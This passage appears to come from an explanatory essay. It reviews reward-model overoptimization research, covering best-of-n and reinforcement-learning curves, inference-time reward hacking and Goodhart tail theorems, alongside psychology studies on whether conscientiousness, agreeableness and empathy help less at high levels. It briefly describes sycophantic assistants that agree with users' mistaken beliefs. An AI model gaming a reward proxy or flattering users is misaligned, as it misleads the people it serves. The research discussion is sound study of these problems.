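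For best-of-*n*, the true reward followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. This has the same form as the invented curve, with *d* in place of *z*. The slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The whole gain has gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning they found

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The slope is now α − β − β log *d*. It is zero when log *d* = α/β − 1, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is β*d*. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

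Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. But the smaller samples already contained much of the curve's shape, which data on people mostly don't. Gao and colleagues argue that regressional error can't explain the fall because it only slows the rise, and they attribute β mainly to the extremal version. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and halving β doubles both the height of the best-of-*n* peak and the distance to it.

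They also worked out what would happen if developers covered the distance in *k* equal stages, collecting fresh judgements and training a new proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes *R* = *d*(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), which moves the peak *k* times further out. They did not test this, but it suggests that developers can safely go further if they collect fresh judgements more often.

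These curves can't be read as curves for kindness, because their horizontal axis is the distance from the starting model, which no one can convert into standard deviations of a human trait. The experiment also used another reward model as the "truth", so it leaves out any gap between what people prefer and what is good for them, which is the main worry about sycophancy.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

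*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the artificial truth with correct answers to test questions. On school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at *n* = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to recognise typical replies and lowered the scores of replies that were unlike them. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at *n* = 512. This is good evidence for the extremal explanation, because the penalty removed most of the fall by keeping replies close to typical ones, without using any information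 about correctness. The penalty helped less on the reasoning tasks, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

A proxy that is wrong in only a few cases can still cause a downturn. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that matched the true reward exactly except among the replies it scored highest, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward still rose and then fell as *n*, the number of replies to pick from, grew, because the pick increasingly came from the top few per cent. Likewise, a warmth rating could be accurate for nearly all conversations and still be a bad thing to maximise.

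Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that as best-of-*n* or similar selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the first lasting decline marks the place to stop. But they state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Let *u* be a reply's rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be 10*u* − 10*u*¹⁰ + 5*u*¹⁰⁰. Best-of-*n* then earns 4.1 on average at *n* = 1, 5.3 at *n* = 3, 3.1 at *n* = 50 and 4.6 at *n* = 1,000, so the average turns twice. The theorem is safe only if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

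Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a proxy has learned from *M* comparisons and the model may move by a KL divergence of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. Moving the model further than about log *M* therefore gains nothing. By this rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. They tested the part about data by training proxies across that range, and the rule accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak reward, though with their smallest proxies they could not distinguish it from plain log *M*.

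In the theory, the curve levels off but does not fall. The ideal proxy in the proof gives each reply the best estimate the data allow, so an unfamiliar reply gets an average score, and pushing harder never lowers the expected good. Real proxies are overconfident about unfamiliar replies. The downturn therefore seems to come from overconfidence. The ceiling comes from the lack of data, so it would remain even if the overconfidence were removed.

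### When more can stay better

This problem does not arise if the measure is the good itself. If a hospital could score an assistant by whether patients recover, a higher score would mean more recoveries. More of a trait could still do harm, but the score would then fall, and nobody would keep increasing the trait.

A proxy with bounded errors is nearly as safe. If a rating is never wrong by more than one point, an option rated 10 is worth at least 9, and one rated 100 is worth at least 99. As long as the rating can keep rising and the bound holds at the new levels, the actual value must eventually rise too. The bound is hard to guarantee, since a rater who was never off by more than a point on ordinary replies may be off by far more on strange ones.

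Errors without a strict limit can also be harmless if very large ones are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy as the good plus an error. If the error is unrelated to the good and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve, then optimising the proxy harder can raise the good without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, enormous errors are common enough to produce almost all of the highest scores, and the expected good drops back to where it started. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), advises against optimising too hard when the error is heavy-tailed, but says "you can go full speed ahead" when it is light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising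 is useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models and found mostly light tails. Their theorem implies that the true reward should then have kept rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because a proxy's errors are related to how good a reply is, and the replies it overrates most tend to be bad.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are unrelated and still classes light-tailed errors as benign. That can't hold for every kind of relation, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose the rater makes large bell-curve errors on replies within one standard deviation of average and none on the rest. Nearly all the very high scores then go to middling replies, and the expected good settles at one standard deviation above average however high the score goes. (They give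 the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

Warmth ratings probably have errors of this related kind. A reply that agrees with a man's mistaken belief about antibiotics may well earn a higher rating than one that corrects him, and the agreement that raises the rating is also what does the harm. The rating is then most wrong where the reply is worst, and bell-curve tails do not prevent this.

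## Studies of conscientiousness and agreeableness in people

Psychologists have looked for the point at which more conscientiousness or agreeableness stops helping, mostly at work, where supervisors' ratings give them an outcome to measure. Several studies report that the benefits peak at levels not far above average. Others, including an analysis of 123 datasets, find little or no decline at higher levels. The studies disagree partly because researchers score questionnaires and test for curved relationships in different ways.

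### The straight-line evidence

*Big five personality traits and performance* combined 54 meta-analyses covering 554,778 people and found the correlations with performance given earlier, 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.10 for agreeableness. The advantages these imply are modest. Someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness should perform about 0.38 standard deviations above average, better than about 65% of people. Someone equally high in agreeableness should perform better than about 58%. Conscientiousness correlated more strongly with performance in education (0.28) than at work (0.20).

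A correlation describes only the best-fitting straight line through the data, so these averages cannot show whether the benefit rises steadily, levels off or falls near the top.

Whether more agreeableness goes with better or worse results depends on the outcome. In *Who Does Well in Life*, which covered 9,646 American adults, more conscientious people earned more, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. More agreeable people earned and saved less, and were also less satisfied once the researchers held other traits constant. This is a general tendency rather than a decline that begins at some high level of agreeableness, so it isn't evidence that people can be too agreeable. It may only mean that agreeable people give up some money for the sake of others.

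### A peak that depends on the job

Pierce and Aguinis (2013), in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, argue that every benefit that seems to rise steadily eventually levels off and often falls, at a point that depends on the context. They draw examples from leadership, hiring and company growth as well as conscientiousness, and like Grant and Schwartz they appeal to the doctrine of the mean.

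The principle is hard to refute, because Pierce and Aguinis count both levelling off and falling as confirmation, and they can explain a straight line by saying that nobody in the sample had enough of the trait. Levelling off is also a much milder result than falling. Pierce and Aguinis call it waste because further increases bring no benefit, but a developer who increased a trait past the point where its benefits level off would do no damage.

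*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on 602 employees of a large public organisation in the American Midwest. The employees rated themselves on 14 statements about conscientiousness, and their supervisors rated how well they did their main tasks. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve, *a* + *bz* − *cz*², which as before peaks at *z* = *b*/(2*c*).

They expected the peak to come earlier in simple jobs. A simple task can use only so much attention, so a typist whose letters are already correct gains nothing from more care and loses speed. An accountant or engineer can put much more care to use. The results for task performance fitted this expectation:

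| | Simple jobs | Complex jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficient (*b*) | 0.23 | 1.07 |
| Squared coefficient (*c*) | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Peak, in standard deviations above average | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Fall in performance from the peak to *z* = 3, in standard deviations | 0.98 | 0.03 |

In simple jobs, people who were barely more conscientious than average did best. Even in those jobs, the fitted curve predicts better performance at three standard deviations above average than at three below. In complex jobs, the curve peaks at a level of conscientiousness that only about three of the 323 people would exceed if scores followed a bell curve, so that peak comes from the shape of the fitted curve more than from anyone's actual performance. Across all jobs, the curve's bend accounted for 1.4% of the variation in task performance, compared with 2.8% for the straight-line effect.

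Le and colleagues then repeated the study with 956 employees of 25 organisations and a longer questionnaire. They found no bend for conscientiousness in task performance, helping colleagues or misconduct, and job complexity made no difference. A sample of this size had about a 95% chance of detecting a bend as large as the one at the public organisation, so sample size probably doesn't explain the result, although Le and colleagues suggest it might. Either the earlier bend was partly luck, or something about that employer or its questionnaire produced it. Results for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) were more consistent, with a bend for helping colleagues in both samples.

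### Two ways to score a questionnaire

In *Uncovering Curvilinear Relationships Between Conscientiousness and Job Performance*, Carter, Dalal and colleagues (2014) offer another explanation for such mixed results. They reviewed 34 earlier tests in seven articles, 15 of which had found a significant curved relationship. They argue that the usual way of scoring questionnaires hides such curves by giving some of the most conscientious people middling scores.

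The usual method, dominance scoring, assumes that more conscientious people agree more strongly with every favourable statement. The researcher gives points for each answer, reverses the points for unfavourable statements and takes the average.

Ideal-point scoring assumes that people agree most with statements that describe someone at their own level of a trait. A person may disagree with "I have a daily planner, but struggle to keep it up to date" because she has no planner, or because hers is always up to date. The researcher first uses everyone's answers to estimate the level of the trait that each statement describes, then finds the level that makes each person's answers most likely.

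In the invented example below, three statements lie at −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 standard deviations from the average. The chance that someone agrees with a statement is e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between the person and the statement. The dominance score gives each person one point for rejecting the unfavourable statement and one point for agreeing with each of the others.

| Person | "I am often late" (−1.5) | "I like to follow the rules" (0.5) | "I redo work until it is flawless" (2.5) | Dominance score | Ideal-point level | Job performance |
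|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | No | Yes | No | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Erik | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Fay | No | No | Yes | 2 | 2.7 | 5 |

Fay follows the rules whether she likes it or not, so she disagrees that she likes to follow them. Dominance scoring therefore gives her the same score as Dana, and average performance seems to rise from 5.5 at a conscientiousness score of 2 to 7 at a score of 3. Ideal-point scoring ranks Fay as the most conscientious of the three, and as conscientiousness increases, performance rises from 6 to 7 and then falls to 5.

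Carter and colleagues compared the methods on 1,258 employees in one dataset and 1,570 employees of a retail chain in another, using eight performance measures in total. They found a significant bend for three of the measures using ordinary average scores and for all eight using ideal-point scores. The ideal-point curves peaked between about 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations above average, and the bends accounted for 0.6% to 2.1% of the variation in performance. Most of these employees had fairly simple jobs in fast food or retail, where Le and colleagues would also expect an early peak.

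Ideal-point scoring may not explain the whole difference. Carter and colleagues also tried a kind of dominance scoring that accounts for how informative each statement is, and found bends for six of the eight measures. In the retail data, this dominance method fitted people's combinations of answers better than the ideal-point method did. Overall, the ideal-point scores predicted performance only about as well as the ordinary ones.

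The choice of scoring method matters more for who ranks highest. An applicant who strongly agrees with every favourable statement ranks first under dominance scoring but not under ideal-point scoring. Carter and colleagues simulated hiring the 100 highest scorers under each method from another 1,737 retail employees. Ideal-point scoring led to 33%, 66% or 100% fewer departures for poor performance than ordinary scoring, depending on the measure of performance they used for the selection. In groups of 100, however, such percentages could mean a fall from three departures to two, one or none.

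### Agreeable students in teams

Studies of work have concentrated on conscientiousness. Curşeu, Ilies and colleagues also tested agreeableness in *Personality characteristics that are valued in teams* (2018). They gave groups of three to six Romanian students (220 students in all) drinking straws, tape and a plastic strip, and asked each group to get an egg into a bowl without breaking it. Afterwards the students rated how much each teammate had contributed to the task and to the group's atmosphere.

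Ratings were highest for students of about average agreeableness. On the fitted curve, a student two standard deviations above average would be rated about a third of a standard deviation below an average student. The researchers suggest that very agreeable members keep quiet about teammates' mistakes and take on too much of others' work. Ratings also peaked near average conscientiousness.

Curşeu and colleagues repeated the study with 314 Dutch students, who arranged 20 concepts from their course into a map. Conscientiousness again showed a bend, with a peak about 0.4 standard deviations above average, but agreeableness did not. The Dutch questionnaire had only two statements for each trait, so it measured agreeableness poorly and could have missed a real bend. In the Romanian sample, four of the five traits showed bends, which weakens that result because the bends might share a cause, such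 as a few students who ticked the ends of every scale.

Teammates' ratings are also only a proxy for the group's success. A student who points out a flaw in the plan may help the group but annoy teammates, and an agreeable student may earn good ratings for going along with a bad idea. The level of agreeableness that earns the highest ratings could therefore differ from the level that makes the group most successful.

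### Why a squared term does not prove an inverted U

The researchers found all these bends by fitting a quadratic curve and checking whether the coefficient of *z*² differed significantly from zero. In *Two Lines* (2018), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn shows that this method can be badly misleading. In some conditions, it always classifies log *x* as an inverted U, even though log *x* rises more and more slowly but never falls.

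The reason is that a quadratic cannot level off. If it bends enough to fit a steep rise and then a flat stretch, it has to come down afterwards. Suppose that an outcome takes these values as a trait rises from 0 to 6:

| Trait score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome that levels off | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outcome that turns down | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

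The best-fitting quadratic has a negative squared term in both cases. For the outcome that levels off, the fitted curve peaks at a trait score of 4.4 and then falls from about 6.5 to 5.6 by the end of the range, although the outcome itself never falls.

Simonsohn's two-lines test avoids this by fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores, without requiring them to meet. In the example, the line through scores 0 to 3 has a slope of 2 for both outcomes. The line through scores 4 to 6 has a slope of 0 for the outcome that levels off and −1.25 for the one that turns down. Real data are noisy, so the test accepts an inverted U only if the first slope is positive, the second is negative and each differs significantly from zero.

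Deciding where to split the data is hard. According to the documentation for the *twolines* software, the procedure starts by fitting a flexible smooth curve and finding its highest or lowest point. It then moves the split to strengthen whichever line has weaker evidence, which weakens the other. Simonsohn (2017) calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure in *Two-lines*. A reader, Yair Heller, later found a case where the test had a false-positive rate of about 20%, and Simonsohn corrected it to allow for noise that varies along the scale.

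*With or Without U* proposes a different correction to the usual test, but Simonsohn objects that the correction is valid only if the true relation is quadratic, which researchers cannot check.

A recent example of the error is a study of 188 workers and their supervisors, which reported that creativity peaked at a moderate level of AI use. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data with the two-lines test and found no significant inverted U (*p* = 0.81). When he left out the people who used AI least, the quadratic regression no longer showed a decline at high use either, because the steep rise among light users had produced the apparent harm among heavy users.

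The same thing could happen with conscientiousness. If careless employees do badly and everyone else does about equally well, a quadratic may show the most conscientious doing worse. Carter and colleagues and Curşeu and colleagues tested for bends with the squared term, so their results cannot rule this out. For the public organisation, Le and colleagues also compared employees on either side of each fitted turning point and found that the correlation changed direction. For misconduct, which conscientiousness should reduce, it went from −0.27 below the turning point to 0.20 above it. This is better evidence of a real reversal than the squared term alone, but the result did not recur with the longer questionnaire.

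### Studies that find little or no decline

*No Evidence of a Curvilinear Relation Between Conscientiousness and Relationship, Work, and Health Outcomes* (Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko, 2019) provides direct evidence against an early peak. It found no bend in any of the three areas, and so no sign that high conscientiousness does harm there.

Nickel and colleagues probably considered the argument about scoring, since one of them, Chernyshenko, had earlier helped develop ideal-point questionnaires. Their result does not rule out a peak in some simple jobs, where speed matters more than care.

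Walmsley, Sackett and Nichols examined such jobs along with many others in *A large sample investigation of the presence of nonlinear personality-job performance relationships* (2018). They analysed 123 datasets from employers that all used the same Big Five questionnaire, which makes the results easier to compare than those of earlier studies. They found minimal evidence of a curved relationship with job performance for any of the five traits. Where performance declined at the top, the average fall was very small, and an employer that hired everyone above a realistic cut-off would almost never get worse workers than those it rejected. Contrary to Le and colleagues' theory, job complexity did not change the shape of the curve.

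In-Sue Oh, who also worked on the 2011 study, and colleagues used machine learning to avoid choosing the shape of the relationship between trait and performance in advance. *Revisiting the nature and strength of the personality–job performance relations* (2025) reports their results for 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company. Performance rose with conscientiousness and then levelled off, without falling at extremely high levels. The relationship between agreeableness and performance was slightly curved. According to the Fox School of Business' summary, the flexible models predicted performance only slightly better than straight lines did.

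These studies suggest that the benefit of conscientiousness at work most likely levels off, though it may decline slightly in some jobs. The evidence for agreeableness is weaker, both for a benefit and for a limit to it. Its average benefit is only about half as large, few researchers have looked for the point where it peaks, and the clearest bend in the curve comes from one sample of students who had just finished an afternoon activity.

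### Perfectionism and submission

Clinicians see people whose carefulness ruins their work. These people deliberate too long, lose sight of a task's purpose in its details and cannot hand over anything imperfect. When this pattern is severe and lasting, psychiatrists diagnose it as obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. Curşeu and colleagues list submissive, gullible, dependent and ingratiating people at the high end of agreeableness. Such people agree with a bad plan to avoid a quarrel, much as a sycophantic AI assistant does.

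Psychologists disagree about whether compulsive perfectionists and submissive people just have very high levels of conscientiousness and agreeableness. If they do, anyone who is conscientious enough will become a compulsive perfectionist. But perfectionists may also have a separate trait, such as a dread of making mistakes, and submissive people may be afraid of rejection rather than unusually considerate. In that case, a person could be extremely careful or kind without these harmful traits.

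Carter and colleagues favour the first view and cite evidence that extreme conscientiousness is not just neuroticism. Extremely conscientious people tend to be more anxious and self-conscious, but they are also less impulsive and no more prone to the other parts of neuroticism. The link between conscientiousness and guilt does not come from neuroticism either. But this evidence does not settle whether a dread of mistakes is part of conscientiousness or only often accompanies it.

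A questionnaire's wording can accidentally determine whether very high conscientiousness appears harmful. Someone who agrees with "I check my work carefully" can do very well at work, but "I check my work so often that I miss deadlines" already describes a problem. If researchers use statements like the second to identify the most conscientious people, those people will do badly at work because of how they were selected.

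If the dread of mistakes is a separate trait from carefulness, a developer who wants a more careful assistant could in principle strengthen carefulness alone. But training might also increase the dread if the two often appear together in human writing.

### No one far beyond the human range

Most of these studies compare different people rather than following the same person as a trait rises. Someone who has been very conscientious for twenty years has had time to find work and friends that suit her. *Investigating the Goldilocks Hypothesis* looked at change within people and found that a moderate increase in conscientiousness was associated with better moods than either no increase or a large one. But the questionnaire may have left no room to record a further increase for people who already scored near the top.

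Some drawbacks of scoring high on a trait also come from human limits that a model does not share. A perfectionist misses deadlines because checking takes hours, but a model might recheck a report twenty times in a few minutes, so its best level of conscientiousness could be much higher than a person's. Its best level of agreeableness could be lower, because colleagues learn to discount praise from someone who likes everything, and a new user of an assistant has not had the chance to learn this.

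The main limitation is that the data don't extend far above the average. In Curşeu and colleagues' Dutch sample, the highest possible score for conscientiousness was only 1.9 standard deviations above average. If conscientiousness follows a bell curve, only about one person in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above average. Probably nobody alive is eight standard deviations above average, the level at which the two invented curves in the previous section led to opposite advice.

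## Studies of empathy in people

Empathy is harder to study than conscientiousness because the word covers several things, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another. Suppose a nurse is sitting with a man who has just learned that his cancer has spread. She may feel some of his dread, which is sharing a feeling. She may work out that he is mostly worried about his daughter, which is understanding, or perspective taking. She may also want things to go better for him, which is concern, or compassion.

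Too much of each would mean something different. If she shares his dread too strongly, she may become so upset that she avoids him, a reaction psychologists call empathic distress. It is hard to see how she could understand him too well, though she might lie awake imagining his situation, and a cruel person could use the same understanding to exploit him. If she is too concerned for him, she may stay at his bedside while her other patients wait.

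Many studies combine these parts of empathy in one score or use one name for different parts. This explains much of the disagreement about whether people can be too empathetic.

### Burnout in nurses and doctors

Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, often with detachment from other people and a sense of achieving little. Reviews disagree about whether more empathetic staff suffer more of it. *Examining the relationship between burnout and empathy in healthcare professionals* (Wilkinson, Whittington and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ten studies. Eight found less burnout among more empathetic staff, and one found more. *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students* (Cairns, Isham and Zachariae, 2024) also notes that more empathetic physicians tend to have less burnout. But an earlier review of five studies suggested that more empathetic nurses tend to have more.

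*Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome* (Maximiano‐Barreto, Raminelli and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies covering 11,971 nurses and looked at the parts of empathy separately. Personal distress, in the table below, is the questionnaire measure closest to empathic distress.

| Part of empathy | Number of studies | Correlation with burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 20 | −0.15 |
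| Perspective taking | 7 | −0.21 |
| Concern | 8 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Personal distress | 6 | +0.30 |

The opposite signs could explain why reviews disagree. If a questionnaire gives equal weight to two uncorrelated parts of empathy, its total score correlates with burnout at the sum of the two parts' correlations divided by √2. A questionnaire about perspective taking and concern would correlate at −0.22, while one about perspective taking and personal distress would correlate at +0.06. For the same nurses, empathy would seem to protect against burnout on the first questionnaire and slightly worsen it on the second. The Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which is common in studies of doctors and nurses, covers perspective taking and concern but not personal distress.

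These correlations do not show that understanding patients prevents burnout. All but one of the 29 studies measured nurses only once, and exhausted nurses may stop trying to see things from their patients' side. Some burnout questionnaires also count detachment from patients as a symptom, so a nurse who has stopped caring scores high on burnout partly by definition. Thirioux, Birault and Jaafari (2016), in *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians*, argue that empathy does protect physicians. But they separate empathy from sympathy and stress the ability to tell one's own feelings from the patient's, which may let a doctor understand a patient's fear without feeling it too.

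### Training people to share feelings or to feel compassion

Experiments that change one part of empathy give better evidence about cause. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki, Singer and colleagues first trained volunteers to share other people's feelings and later trained the same volunteers in compassion. After the empathy training, videos of people suffering made them feel worse than before. A comparison group that did memory training instead did not show this rise in negative feelings. The compassion training reversed the rise and increased positive feelings. In brain scans, the two kinds of training increased activity in separate networks.

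The study was small. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took the empathy and compassion training and 28 took the memory training, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Each course lasted a day, with practice at home. The compassion course always came second, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the effect of the empathy training wore off. A group that took a second empathy course instead would have shown whether it did.

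An earlier experiment tested compassion training by itself. In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2013) compared 28 women who learned to extend the warmth they felt for a loved one to strangers with 30 who learned a memory technique. After the compassion training, the women reported more positive feelings even while watching people in distress. Their negative feelings did not fall, although the researchers had expected them to. Compassion seems to add warmth without removing the distress, at least after one day of training.

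The results suggest that people can strengthen concern without increasing distress. They don't show how much concern would be too much, because neither experiment compared several levels of it. The amount participants practised also had no measurable relation to how much they changed.

*Differential benefits of mental training types* gives some further evidence that the parts of empathy respond to different training. Exercises aimed at feelings such as compassion raised compassion more than exercises in perspective taking did, but the difference was barely statistically significant and depended on which exercises people did first.

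### Does depression rise at the highest levels of empathy?

Three studies of depression and distress tested directly for a turning point. *Quadratic associations between empathy and depression and the moderating influence of dysregulation* (Tully, Ames and colleagues, 2016) reports questionnaire results from 304 American students. Symptoms of depression were lowest among students with moderate perspective taking and higher among those with less or more of it.

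The results for concern were less clear. Tully and colleagues say that among students who managed their emotions well, depression was lowest at moderate concern. But the squared term they report for these students is negative, which would make depression highest at moderate concern. The term also falls just short of statistical significance. They removed any score more than three standard deviations from the average, so their curves don't cover the most extreme scores.

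Powell (2018), in *Individual differences in emotion regulation*, tried to reproduce the curve with 844 students at a British university and a different questionnaire. Depression fell steadily as understanding rose, with no sign of a bend. Stress fell until understanding was about 0.75 standard deviations above average, then rose. On the fitted curve, students two standard deviations above average in understanding score about 0.3 points higher for stress than average students, on a scale that runs to 21, while those two standard deviations below average score nearly two points higher. Even if the bend is real, very low understanding goes with much more stress than very high understanding.

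Powell found that students who shared other people's feelings more were more depressed, anxious and stressed, and found no threshold at which this link began. The link with depression disappeared among students who were good at reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting situation in a way that makes it less upsetting.

The largest of the three studies also has the best evidence for a turning point. Belcher, van Marle and colleagues (2025), in *Too much of a good thing?*, surveyed 2,998 women online. Diagnoses of depression and anxiety generally became rarer as empathy rose, then more common at the highest levels. The effects were small, and the women answered only once, so depression might also have changed how they responded to other people or described themselves. All three studies tested for a turning point with a squared term. As the studies of conscientiousness showed, this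 method can suggest a turn where a benefit only levels off.

Belcher and colleagues used one overall score, so they could not tell which part of empathy accounted for the rise. Other evidence points to distress. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* reports that personal distress was associated with depression and anxiety, but concern was not, in samples of 259 and 938 people from the general population. Some of this link may come from the wording of the questions. Tully and colleagues quote a statement from the usual empathy questionnaire, "In emergency situations, I feel apprehensive and ill-at-ease". It does not mention anyone else's feelings, so an anxious person would agree with it whether or not he was empathetic.

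The benefit of empathy can follow an inverted U as a person's overall score rises, even if the effect of each part of empathy does not. Suppose concern brings a benefit that levels off, 0.67(1 − e^(−0.3*z*)), the same invented curve as in the section on extrapolation. Suppose also that sharing others' feelings reduces that benefit by 0.1*z*, and that each person has the same level, *z*, of both. The net benefit then peaks at *z* = 2.3 and falls to zero at about *z* = 5.4. If someone could raise concern without raising sharing, the net benefit would never fall.

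On burnout and distress, the studies of nurses and the training experiments suggest that one part of empathy harms people while others help or do no harm. The rise that Belcher and colleagues found could reflect a true turning point, but it could also come from distress within the overall score. Nobody has yet established an inverted U for understanding or concern alone.

Depression and burnout also harm the person who empathises. An AI assistant that never becomes exhausted might avoid them, but harm to other people is more likely to carry over from human empathy to an AI's.

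### When concern for one person is unfair to others

In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues reported two experiments in which empathy led people to act unfairly. In one, students heard about Sheri Summers, a fictional child they believed was real, who was seriously ill and waiting for help from a charity. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. The students could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

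In the other experiment, participants decided which of two people would get a pleasant task and which an unpleasant one. Those whom the researchers had led to feel empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person. Afterwards, they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so empathy had outweighed their view of what was right without changing it.

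The harm came from the gap between the students' concern for one person and their concern for everyone else. Suppose a student's concern for Sheri is 6, his concern for the child she would displace is 3, and he breaks the rules only if the gap is more than 4. The gap is 3, so he leaves the list alone. If both concerns double, to 12 and 6, the gap grows to 6 and he moves Sheri up. If each instead rises by 6 points, the gap is still 3 and he doesn't move her. More concern is therefore dangerous when it widens the gap and his sense of fairness does not grow with it. An AI assistant may face a similar gap, because it usually hears from its user and not from the people the user's request affects.

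### Paul Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks such problems make empathy a bad moral guide. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as someone else does, including feeling her pain, rather than understanding what she thinks. A person can feel the pain of one child trapped in a well, but not the pain of a million people in a table of statistics. In a 2013 *New Yorker* piece (quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy), Bloom accepts that parents and lovers need empathy. But he objects to using it to decide policy, where he thinks it often leads to irrational and cruel choices. He recommends compassion instead, which he calls "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine).

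In *Against Empathy*, a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, Bloom lists some of the researchers he disagrees with. Martin Hoffman sees empathy as the core from which morality develops in children, and Frans de Waal as the core from which morality evolved. Both could be right without refuting Bloom. A child may need to feel other people's pain to learn that hurting them is wrong, yet make better decisions by other means as an adult. Simon Baron-Cohen's view that evil is simply the erosion of empathy conflicts more directly with Bloom's. Batson's experiments count against Baron-Cohen's view, because the participants who felt more empathy acted worse by their own standards.

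Another critic, Jamil Zaki, uses "empathy" to cover sharing, understanding and caring about other people's inner lives. He points out that people help those they empathise with and are less likely to stereotype them. Bloom answered him in *Empathy, Schmempathy* (2017). They disagree partly about the word, since what Zaki calls empathy includes the compassion that Bloom recommends.

Batson's findings also create a problem for Bloom. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) argues that concern for someone in need produces a real desire to help them, and reports strong support from 35 years of experiments. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that this concern means feeling for the other person rather than sharing their feelings. The students who moved Sheri up the list may therefore have acted out of something close to compassion.

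Bloom could reply that he recommends a more distanced compassion than the students felt. Training might produce it, since the course that Klimecki and colleagues used teaches people to extend warmth to strangers and eventually to everyone. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* reports that a similar one-day course made people more helpful. But people who help more do not necessarily divide their help fairly. To test Bloom's view, researchers could give Sheri's file to trained and untrained people and compare how often each group leaves her place on the waiting list unchanged.

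### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are unusually friendly and trusting, often from infancy. The syndrome is one of the few natural cases of sociability well beyond the usual level. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* reports that it affects between one person in 7,500 and one in 20,000, and describes children who seek contact with people indiscriminately and have little sense of danger from strangers.

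Their friendliness puts them at risk. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* describes experiments in which they rated unfamiliar faces as more approachable than other people of the same age did, and more often chose to approach faces that looked untrustworthy. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes* says they are vulnerable partly because they behave much the same way with strangers as with people they know. They strongly desire company but have difficulty with friendships, which *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* attributes to poor social judgement.

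Trust at this level may not be harmful in people without Williams syndrome. The syndrome results from the loss of 25 to 27 genes, and *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* lists intellectual disability, anxiety and unusual perception of faces among its effects. A person who is equally eager to meet strangers but good at judging them might come to little harm.

Brain recordings suggest that people with Williams syndrome judge trustworthiness differently. In *Abnormalities in early visual processes are linked to hypersociability*, the brains of adults without the syndrome responded more strongly to untrustworthy faces within a tenth of a second. People with the syndrome instead responded more strongly to trustworthy faces, and slightly later. They may approach dangerous strangers partly because they miss the warning signs in a face, and not only because they like people so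 much.

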